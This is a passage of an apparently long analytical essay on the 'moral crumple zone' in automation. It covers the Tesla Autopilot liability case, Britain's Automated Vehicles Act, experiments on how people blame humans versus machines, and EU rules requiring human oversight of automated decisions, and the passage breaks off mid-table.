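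Tesla also asked the judge to cancel or at least reduce the punitive damages. It said that Florida law capped them at three times the compensatory damages it owed, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution capped them at the same amount as the compensatory damages, about $43 million.

Bloom refused in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. The appeal appears to be still pending as of December 2026.

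The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will discourage innovation. If a company that adds one safety feature becomes liable for leaving out others, it may decide to add none. This worry is reasonable for automatic braking because, as the Chamber notes, a car that stops for a phantom hazard could be hit from behind. The argument is less persuasive for restricting Autopilot to certain roads, because Tesla had already chosen that restriction and printed it in the manual.

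The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that a court can't impose punitive damages on a manufacturer when someone else bears most of the fault. If the appeals court agrees, McGee's 67% share of the fault will have both reduced Tesla's compensatory damages and cancelled its punitive damages. This argument is morally weak, because McGee's recklessness has no bearing on how badly Tesla behaved. The foundation's other arguments, that Tesla met industry standards and kept improving its warnings, at least concern the company's own conduct. A Florida appeals court accepted similar arguments in another Autopilot case in 2025.

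McGee was not a moral crumple zone. He had a clear view, a working brake and his foot on the accelerator, and the jury seems to have treated him fairly in dividing the fault. Blaming him saved Tesla about $86 million in compensatory damages but did little to shield the company, which still owes $243 million unless it wins the appeal.

Both McGee and Aziz Riad went through a junction at speed with Autopilot on. The California court had to decide only whether Aziz Riad was guilty, while the Florida jury had to divide the fault between McGee and the manufacturer. The Florida plaintiff also had every reason to investigate the manufacturer, which was richer than the driver. A driver may therefore take all the blame in a criminal court for the kind of crash that a civil court would blame partly on the manufacturer.

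### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles much of the question of blame before any crash happens. It lets the government authorise particular vehicles as self-driving and changes who is legally responsible for the driving while an authorised feature is on.

The person in the driver's seat then becomes a "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Under section 47, this person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, so they are not guilty of an offence if it speeds or runs a red light. The immunity has exceptions, and it does not cover offences unrelated to the driving, such as having no insurance.

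Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that takes over responsibility for how the vehicle drives and may be its manufacturer, according to the law firm SHMA. Insurers compensate victims under an earlier 2018 law. A company that breaks the rules can be fined or lose its authorisation. Giving false safety information can be a crime if it leads to death or serious injury, according to another law firm, Ashfords.

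The Act also deals with two of the problems in the Tesla cases. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must specify how a driver engages the feature and the locations and circumstances it is intended for. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Act also restricts how companies market both automated and other vehicles, which should make it harder to sell a Level 2 car as one that drives itself.

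#### What happens at a transition demand

When an authorised car reaches a situation it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway for which the government approved it, it issues a "transition demand", a signal that the user-in-charge must take control within a set period. The car must keep driving safely during that period and respond safely if nobody takes over, for example by stopping. The user's immunity lasts until the period ends. The user is then responsible for the driving again, even if they have not touched the wheel.

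This removes the worst version of the problem, in which users are blamed for failing to notice a mistake the car made without asking for help. The law no longer depends on people being able to watch a reliable machine for hours, and it gives them time to take over, which the pilots of flight 447 did not have.

The handoff problem remains, though it is smaller. Suppose a car gives its user ten seconds to take over before some roadworks. Most people will manage, but studies of takeover times have found that a minority of drivers need much longer. Someone who takes eleven seconds could be legally responsible for a car that has just stopped in a live lane. Another user might grab the wheel after three seconds without understanding the situation and swerve into a van. A court would then have to decide what to expect of a careful driver who had just been watching a film.

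The risk of unfair blame will depend largely on how long the period is and what the car does afterwards. Few people will be blamed for a takeover they could not have managed if regulators allow enough time for slow drivers and require the car to stop safely when no one takes over. If the time is set for the average driver, the Act will have moved the moral crumple zone to the few seconds after the alarm, because slower drivers could be blamed for not reacting in time.

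The user's immunity could also leave nobody to prosecute for a death, because the company would mostly face regulatory penalties unless prosecutors could prove a separate crime such as corporate manslaughter. That is better than convicting a user who had no duty to watch the road, but it may not satisfy bereaved families.

#### How far the Act applies

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but section 46, which defines the user-in-charge, did not take effect then. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so British drivers do not appear to have the immunity yet.

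Even when fully in force, the Act would not protect a driver in McGee's position. It gives immunity only to users of vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A Level 2 system would not qualify because it needs constant supervision, and the motorist supervising it would still be the driver in law.

### Robotaxi monitors and remote staff

Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, but companies still employ people to supervise the cars. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. A monitor in that seat has no steering wheel or pedals, and so has less control than the safety driver had in Tempe. If the company's instructions still made the monitor responsible for preventing crashes, the monitor would become a moral crumple zone in an accident.

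Other staff work remotely and can intervene when a car gets stuck. In July 2026 Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described a Tesla crash report to NHTSA that was formally classified as a "remote operator collision". Like "pilot error", the label names the person but leaves out what they could see on the screen, how long the signal took to reach the car, and why the car needed help. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five interventions by remote operators in Tesla's crash reports and cited them as a reason to doubt that the cars are at Level 4. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, and the count does not show whether the operators caused the crashes or were trying to help a car already in trouble.

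The new rules mostly concern companies. After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, Texas began requiring licences and emergency response plans for robotaxi fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In Britain, a licensed operator will have to oversee any authorised vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge.

Holding a company responsible does not settle whether its employee is also responsible. No American court appears to have ruled on whether a safety monitor or remote operator is legally the driver of a robotaxi, or what standard of care they owe. Prosecutors could still charge a remote operator, as they charged the safety driver in Tempe. A fair decision would require the company's records of what the operator saw, how many cars they were watching and how long they had to act.

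## Experiments on whom people blame, 2020 to 2026

Court cases are a poor guide to whether people generally blame operators too much, because accidents differ in so many ways. Psychologists have instead tested the idea with experiments. Elish's argument implies that if a person and a machine have the same control over an accident and make the same mistake, people will blame the person more than the machine or its manufacturer.

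The experiments also help test whether people blame operators out of habit or convenience. People who fill in online questionnaires have nothing to gain from protecting a carmaker, so if they also blame the operator too much, convenience can't be the whole explanation.

### How a vignette experiment works

Most of the experiments use vignettes, or short made-up stories. The researchers write several versions that differ in one detail, give each participant a version at random, and ask how much each party is to blame. For example, one group might read that Ruth overlooked the gauge at the waterworks for fifty minutes, and another that a backup computer did. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their ratings probably comes from the detail that differed.

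Participants in these experiments know that nobody died. They also get all the facts at once from a neutral narrator, whereas the public learned about Three Mile Island from headlines and press releases. The ratings can show that people treat a human and a machine differently, but not which treatment is right. A machine can't feel guilt or suffer from punishment, so one could argue that it deserves no blame and that participants who give it 57 points out of 100 blame it too much. Ratings of the manufacturer are easier to interpret, because the people who run a company can deserve blame.

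### When the human and the car make the same mistake

Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) ran the best-known experiments. They asked Americans about cars controlled by a driver and a monitor, who must step in if the driver makes a mistake. A human or a machine could fill either role. In one story, the driver heads straight for a pedestrian and the monitor does not swerve, so both make a mistake and the pedestrian dies. In another, the driver is on a safe course but the monitor swerves and kills a pedestrian, so only the monitor makes a mistake. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

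When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed whichever one had made it. In the first study, a machine monitor that swerved into a pedestrian received a blame score of 84, and a human monitor that did the same received 87. Across the studies, the researchers found no reliable difference between blame for humans and blame for machines.

The results changed when both made a mistake. An earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants:

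| Who drives | Who monitors | Rating of the driver | Rating of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants blamed a machine 11 to 15 points less when it shared the car with a human than with another machine, but they hardly blamed the human more. A human monitor's blame score was 73 alongside a machine and 74 alongside another human. The second study had a similar result. A fully automated car scored 76, while a machine sharing control scored 60 as the driver and 49 as the monitor. Humans scored slightly less when they shared control than when they drove alone.

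This only half fits the crumple zone metaphor. The human's presence reduced the blame placed on the machine, but that blame did not shift to the human, so the total fell. If people misjudged these stories, they were too lenient on the machine and its maker.

#### How large the difference is

Participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies in which both made a mistake, but the size of the gap varied widely.

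- In the first two studies it was about 17 points.
- In the third, where the choice was between killing one pedestrian and killing five, it was 3.6 points.
- In the fourth, which presented the story as a newspaper article to 375 people, it was 10.7 points.
- In the fifth, which showed the same kind of article to a nationally representative sample of 2,000, it was 2.6 points.

Awad and Levine present the fifth study as a replication. The gap is statistically reliable and points the same way in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, but at roughly 69 points for the human and 66 for the machine, it is too small to matter much. The first four studies recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Where the researchers recorded ages, the median was about 33, compared with 49 in the representative sample. Age might explain some of the difference, though the researchers did not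 test this.

The largest and most representative study therefore gives the prediction its weakest support. Awad and Levine expect juries to be biased towards clearing carmakers when driver and car both make mistakes, and suggest that federal regulators may need to set safety standards instead. A gap of 2.6 points is a weak reason for federal standards, though there may be other good reasons for them.

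### When the driver had little chance to take over

Nothing prevented the humans in those stories from swerving, so they had much more control than Elish's operators. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, came closer to her cases by describing a driver who has to take over at once.

They recruited 250 people with driving licences and gave each of them one of five stories. In all of them a partly automated car drives well for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle, and asks the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails and the car crashes. The stories differ in what Robyn was doing beforehand:

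- paying full attention to the car and the road;
- looking for a podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds;
- thinking about dinner for a few seconds;
- reading news articles on the screen for a few minutes;
- daydreaming about holiday plans.

Participants rated how aware Robyn was, how able she was to take control, and how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were. On the 100-point scale, they rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below Robyn's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below hers. These gaps are far larger than any that Awad and Levine found.

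Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to take over. But those who thought her less able did not hold her less responsible or shift responsibility to the manufacturer. The study was large enough to make this fairly convincing. Even at the end of the margin of error most favourable to the driver, a driver rated 30 points less able would have been rated only about 7 points less responsible. It also made no difference whether Robyn had chosen to read the news or her mind had wandered, although people can put down a screen much more easily than they can stop daydreaming.

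This is the best experimental evidence for Elish's claim, because the participants themselves judged that the driver had less control but blamed her just as much. Their reasoning also resembles the inference from role responsibility to blame that creates a moral crumple zone. Many explained their ratings by writing that Robyn was supposed to supervise the car, that she had accepted this by using it, or that the manual would have told her so. The few who mentioned that drivers react slowly or are easily distracted held her less responsible.

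The question was weak, however, because the researchers asked how "responsible" each party was and deliberately left the word broad enough to cover causal, legal, moral and role responsibility. A participant who gave Robyn 80 points may have meant only that taking over was her job, which is true. The paper's title also goes further than the stories, which never say that Robyn could not have avoided the crash. A participant could reasonably blame her for making herself unable to respond by reading the news for several minutes.

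#### Passengers with no control at all

*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants in total, about people who had no control over a vehicle that injured a pedestrian. The person was the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger of a driverless taxi, or a passenger of an ordinary taxi. Participants held the owner and the driverless taxi passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They did so in both China and South Korea, and even when the owner or passenger was not in the vehicle.

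Participants thought these people should have foreseen what might happen if they used a driverless vehicle, but did not think they had more control. That expectation is reasonable for an owner who ignores a safety recall. It is unfair to someone who hails a robotaxi, because that person knows no more about the software than an ordinary passenger knows about the driver's eyesight.

The comparison with the ordinary taxi passenger is useful because people tend to give some blame to anyone named in a questionnaire. In Awad and Levine's second study, passengers in a fully automated car received a blame rating of about 30 for a death they could not have prevented. The maker of an ordinary car, or the car itself, received 36 when the human driver failed to swerve. A rating of 30 may therefore mean very little, and only differences between ratings are of much use.

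### Firefighters and driverless ambulances

In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who might one day operate such vehicles. They asked the staff to imagine an ambulance that drives itself, so that nobody on board needs to touch the wheel or pedals, and to say who would be most responsible if it crashed.

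For a crash on an ordinary journey, 21 of the 34 participants chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For a crash on an emergency call, when the crew might be busy keeping a patient alive, 19 still chose the crew, nine chose the system or its manufacturer, and six chose the fire department. Those who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average.

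The fire staff trusted the ambulance less and were more anxious about it on emergency calls, but 30 of the 34 named the same responsible party in both situations. They seem to have assigned responsibility based on the crew's role more than on what the crew could do at the time.

Many of these people would be the crew, so they had good reason to blame the manufacturer. That counts against convenience as an explanation for whom they blamed. At the dairy Douer and colleagues studied, by contrast, the control-room operator excused a colleague for obeying a false alert.

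A survey of 34 people at one station can only suggest what to study next. The questionnaire did not include a description of the crash or whether the crew could have intervened, so some staff may have pictured a paramedic ignoring an emergency stop button. It also left "operational responsibility" undefined, and a professional might accept it out of pride without thinking that the crew had done anything wrong. One respondent said they would not use automated driving if the driver could be responsible for a crash that happened while it was on.

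### When people blame the machine more

Other experiments point in the opposite direction. Liu and Du asked participants about crashes of partly automated cars, caused by either the automation or the human driver. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its maker when the automation caused the crash than they did in crashes caused by a human. They also judged those crashes more severe and less acceptable, and thought the victims should receive more compensation. These results held whether the victim was injured or killed.

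The judgments of severity and compensation are the most informative, because an injury is no worse when a computer causes it. Liu and Du suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke more anger and other negative feelings, which lead people to assign more blame. They worry that the public will overreact to such crashes, whereas Awad and Levine worry that it will underreact.

Comparisons of driverless and human-driven cars show a similar pattern. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability* (title shortened), participants watched or read about simulated accidents that were identical except for who was driving.

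Participants blamed the autonomous vehicle more in five of the six scenarios and the human far more in the sixth. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* attributes such differences to what people believe these vehicles can do.

Legal training may not remove the bias. Rachlinski and Wistrich studied sitting judges in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*. Their results suggest that judges will treat autonomous vehicles more harshly than conventional ones, according to a post of the same title on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. However, no human supervises the autonomous vehicle in this comparison, so there is no one to draw blame away from it.

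Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no bias toward blaming either humans or machines. Their 628 participants read about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. In the last of the three studies, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other, as if blame had a fixed total. If people generally do this, a company gains by drawing attention to its operator's mistakes.

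### A chat assistant that took the blame

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, reversed Elish's idea by suggesting that an AI can absorb blame that would otherwise fall on a person. Their participants, unlike those in the other studies, took part in the event they judged.

Each of 113 students messaged a partner by phone and tried to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner was secretly working for the researchers and followed a script, either agreeing pleasantly or refusing to cooperate, with messages like "Nope!" Half the students used WhatsApp, and the others used Google Allo, which suggested replies written by AI. Afterwards the students divided 100% of the responsibility for the outcome between themselves, their partner and, if they had used Allo, the AI.

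After failed conversations, WhatsApp users gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, and Allo users gave 64.0%. The students gave themselves about the same share with either app. Allo users gave the remainder, roughly 16%, to the AI, but a few students who blamed it heavily raised that average, which drops to 7.5% without the extreme answers. After successful conversations, they gave the AI almost no responsibility.

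The partner never used the AI's suggestions, so the AI had no control over the failure. It still received some of the blame, much as people do in Elish's account.

The experiment has a flaw that could explain much of the result. Only the Allo users could choose "AI" as an answer. Because the numbers had to add up to 100, any points given to the AI reduced the other two shares, and the partner's was by far the larger. A fairer test would have given WhatsApp users a third option too, such as "the app". The students also trusted their partner more on Allo even when the conversation went well, so they may have judged the partner more kindly overall.

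Another possible explanation is that the students were unsure who had written the messages. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues found in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. A rude reply might have come from a menu of suggestions, so people can infer less from it about the sender. This doubt doesn't arise when a driver fails to brake, because everyone knows the driver controlled the pedal.

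### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by who made a mistake. In Liu and Du's stories either the automation or the human caused the crash, so when the automation did, participants had no human error to focus on. The bias against humans appears mainly when both fail. *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also found that people held a test driver more responsible than the manufacturer in such crashes, though they still held the manufacturer partly responsible. Liu worked on both studies, so the same researcher has found both patterns in different kinds of crash. Both human and machine also failed in Elish's main cases, since the operators at Three Mile Island shut off the pumps and a pilot of flight 447 held the nose up.

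Blame also depends on whether the driver could take over. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver had no way to override it. But in their own experiment, people who thought the driver less able to take over did not blame her less. These results suggest that people consider whether a driver has a steering wheel, but give little weight to whether she has time to use it. If so, a company that keeps the wheel leaves the driver exposed to blame, even if the automation has made her unlikely to use it well.

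The answers participants can choose from also affect the results. Beckers and colleagues let participants rate the driver, car and manufacturer separately, so someone could give all three 100. The fire staff in Himeji had to pick one party, so their answers couldn't show whether they thought responsibility was shared. Most of these experiments also leave out the people who Elish thinks escape notice, such as the manager who put off a repair or the official who approved a design, so participants can't blame them. The Himeji survey did offer the employer as an answer, and five or six of the 34 chose it.

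Finally, the researchers asked different questions. Awad and Levine asked about blame and cause, Beckers and colleagues about responsibility in general, and Liu and Du about compensation as well. Someone can consistently put most of the blame on a careless driver and think the carmaker should pay the victim generously, because it has more money and can fix the software. The Florida jury in the Tesla case reached a somewhat similar verdict.

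### Elish's claim, juries and the press

The experiments support a narrower claim than Elish's. People with nothing at stake sometimes judge a human more harshly than a machine that made the same mistake, and they make little allowance for how hard it is to take over from a machine. Since they gain nothing by blaming the human, these results favour habit over convenience as an explanation. But people do not blame humans more in every kind of accident, and the bias was tiny in the representative American sample. If the blame for a real accident falls overwhelmingly on an operator whose conduct doesn't justify it, habit alone probably doesn't explain why. Press releases, the prosecutor's choice of charges and the company's interests may explain more of the blame than these experiments can detect.

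None of the experiments reproduces a jury, whose members hear days of evidence, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade one another. Awad and Levine acknowledge that expert witnesses and careful instructions can reduce bias, and that opinion pieces and community leaders also shape how the public reacts to a crash. The verdict against Tesla shows that a jury can blame a driver heavily without clearing the manufacturer, though one verdict is weak evidence about juries in general.

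*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* analysed news reports from 2015 to 2025 and found distracted driving among the causes of 28.7% of crashes involving partly automated vehicles, compared with 9.8% of crashes involving other vehicles. Reporters may be quicker to look for a distracted driver when the car was helping to drive, or drivers of these cars may really be more distracted, as research on automation complacency would predict. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the news reports with investigators' findings on the same crashes.

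A simpler experiment could test whether people blame operators less after reading research on how badly humans monitor automation. Beckers and colleagues did not tell their participants about this research, and most of the participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. Half of a new group could read a one-page summary of the research before judging Robyn. If they blamed her much less than the other half did, brief expert testimony could correct the bias in court. If they didn't, lawmakers would have a stronger reason to set the division of liability in advance, as Britain has begun to do for self-driving cars.

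## Laws that require a human in the loop, 2016 to 2026

Britain's new driving law will protect people from prosecution for what a self-driving car does. For automated decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, EU lawmakers instead required a person to check the machine. Critics think such rules create moral crumple zones, because they give someone the duty to catch errors without making sure that anyone could catch them.

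### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A typical example is a loan refusal made by an algorithm without human involvement.

The right has exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not expressly require human review to be one of them. A benefits agency acting under such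 a law may therefore not have to offer claimants human review, while an online lender relying on contract or consent must make it available to customers.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each decision. European data protection authorities tried to close it in 2018 with guidelines that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies lenders with credit scores. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) interpret the case as one where a person formally had the final choice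 but in practice accepted the machine's answer.

The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft from the member governments appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with negotiations between the EU institutions to follow (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The 2016 wording stays in force until those negotiations finish.

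### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision. The EU AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that make AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, while Annex I concerns AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

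Article 14 is mainly about design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
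- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

Under a rule reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, nobody may act on a system's identification of someone from their face or other biometric data until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, a false match can deprive someone of their liberty, but the rule does not apply there if the law considers two checks disproportionate.

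Article 26 requires deployers to appoint overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Together the two articles describe a capable overseer with a well-designed screen, but they do not mention workload. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can add a warning about automation bias to the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles each day.

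#### When the duties apply

The oversight duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

If a system is already in use before the relevant date, the duties generally apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Companies therefore have a reason to introduce a system before the relevant date and avoid significant changes to its design afterwards.

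The same regulation softened a duty that was already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still separately requires trained overseers.

### The critics' case

Ben Green (2022), a technology policy scholar, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that the policies assume people can reliably tell an algorithm's good advice from bad, which research contradicts. People follow algorithms that are wrong and overrule ones that are right, and telling them to use their judgment does not enable them to do it well.

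He concluded that oversight rules lend legitimacy to flawed systems, since an agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. He also concluded that the rules shift accountability, because when the algorithm does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, described how a rule that covers only full automation can make operators more likely to be blamed for decisions they don't control. He used "quasi-automation" to mean that a person merely rubber-stamps the output of an otherwise automatic system, and discussed self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger data, and social media moderation. Because a person is present, the rules for purely automated decisions do not apply. Under the rules for human decisions, that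 person counts as the one who decided and is therefore liable despite not being in control.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, traced part of the problem to lawmakers who do not specify what the person is for. They identified nine jobs that a human in the loop may have:

- correcting mistakes, including biased ones and ones that arise in unusual situations;
- taking over or shutting the system down when it fails;
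- giving reasons for the decision;
- protecting the dignity of the people affected;
- taking the liability or the censure;
- standing in for human values, or serving as proof that somebody has done something;
- slowing the process down;
- preserving a human job;
- helping users deal with the system.

A human in the loop may be there to correct mistakes, which takes expertise and time, or to absorb liability, which takes only a name and a signature. A manager or legislator who refers only to "a human in the loop" could mean either job. If nobody specifies which, the employee can end up with the liability by default.

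In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes the position of social workers who use algorithms in child welfare or housing. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. The dairy workers in Douer and colleagues' study judged the control-room operator similarly.

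Htin goes too far in claiming that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Negligence law requires reasonable care, and someone who takes it has not breached the duty just because an error got through. The danger, which Htin also discusses, is that a court will misjudge what was reasonable after seeing how badly things turned out.

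Ben Green's point about legitimacy depends on what an agency would do if the law didn't require human review. If the agency would have dropped a bad algorithm, the human reviewer has helped keep the algorithm in use. But the agency might instead have run the same algorithm with no reviewer, which would be worse for anyone whose case a reviewer would have corrected.

### The defenders' case

Human reviewers do catch some errors. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. A fault in the tool made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

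This result comes from one office, and the workers did not catch every wrong score. But it comes from a real workplace where decisions have serious consequences, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people simply follow the algorithm. The workers could also compare the score with information from the call and county records, which someone who sees only the algorithm's conclusion cannot do.

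A reviewer does not always need to be as good at the task as the machine because, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, recognising an error can take less ability than producing the right answer. A clerk may not know how much housing support a family should get but can still see that a letter demanding €90,000 from a pensioner needs a second look. This partly answers Bainbridge's doubt that an operator can check a more capable computer, though mainly for glaring errors rather than subtle ones.

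Defenders also argue that human review benefits the person affected. Someone who has lost their income may want another person to take their account seriously, whether or not the result changes. Article 22 protects something like this through the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. This argument fails if the reviewer cannot change the decision, because offering such a review comes close to deceiving the person.

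Respect for the person is a better reason to review decisions on request than to require a human signature on every file. People who object usually bring new information, and a reviewer who sees only their cases can spend longer on each. But people who do not understand the decision, or who fear the agency, may never object.

Finally, a human decision-maker keeps somebody answerable. A claimant can ask an official for reasons, and the official can admit a mistake and correct it. Debates about "meaningful human control" of weapons reflect a similar hope. Kiener argued that being answerable for a harm is different from deserving blame for it. An agency could therefore ask its staff to explain their decisions without making them liable for the algorithm's errors. Beckers and colleagues' experiment suggests that the public may not respect this distinction. The answerable person could also be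 the manager who approved the system, who knows more about why the agency uses it.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Critics and defenders agree more about what good oversight would need. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions from Sterz and co-authors (2024): the overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and intend to fulfill the purpose of the oversight. Wagner's criteria include the overseer's available time, qualifications, access to information and authority to change the outcome. In a workplace, these amount to about five practical requirements.

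| Condition | What it means at work | In the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to examine the case, without other work competing for attention | Not mentioned, though "support" could include it |
| Information | The evidence behind the output, and some sign of how sure the system is | Partly, in the design duties of Article 14 |
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject and of how the system tends to fail | Yes, in Articles 14 and 26 |
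| Authority to refuse | Power to change or stop the result | Yes, in Articles 14 and 26 |
| Protection from penalty | No punishment for disagreeing in good faith or for taking longer | Not mentioned |

Some of these conditions have stronger evidence than others. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments on complacency support giving reviewers time free of other work, and the Pennsylvania study supports giving them independent information.

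The case for training is weaker if training means telling people about automation bias. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated fire, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes before. Seeing the robot fail was about as vivid a warning as anyone could give them, and it made no difference. Htin recommends practising how to respond to failures, for example in exercises where a hospital's diagnostic AI produces a false finding. The practice also has to resemble a real failure, which the simulator training of flight 447's copilots did not. American railway regulations already require training on the limitations of automated train control.

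Protection from penalty is the most complicated condition, because fear of punishment can stop an employee from overruling the machine, but removing all consequences could make employees careless. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. An employer can protect reviewers and still hold them accountable by judging how they examined a case, and by treating careful disagreement with the machine the same as careful agreement.

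These studies examined the conditions separately, so they do not show how often an ordinary office meets all five, or whether meeting only four helps much. For example, a reviewer with expertise and authority but no time may be no better than no reviewer.

### Three kinds of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues tried to describe more precisely how much a person contributes to an automated decision. They used the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a query to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In their model, the oracle is a person. The whole system is Tᶠ, where T is the program and f is the way the person answers its queries.

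Many questions that a program puts to its user do not affect the result. A question counts as a "real query" only if the program branches at that point and at least two branches have different sets of possible outputs. Pressing an emergency stop does not count, because it ends the process without any output. Systems fall into three kinds, depending on how many real queries they make. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three kinds with a car's route planner.

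| Kind | Real queries | Route planner | What it implies for responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects the only route offered | It is clear who let the result through, but that person did not shape it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver picks one of several routes | The result is easy to link to the person, who depends on what the machine shows |
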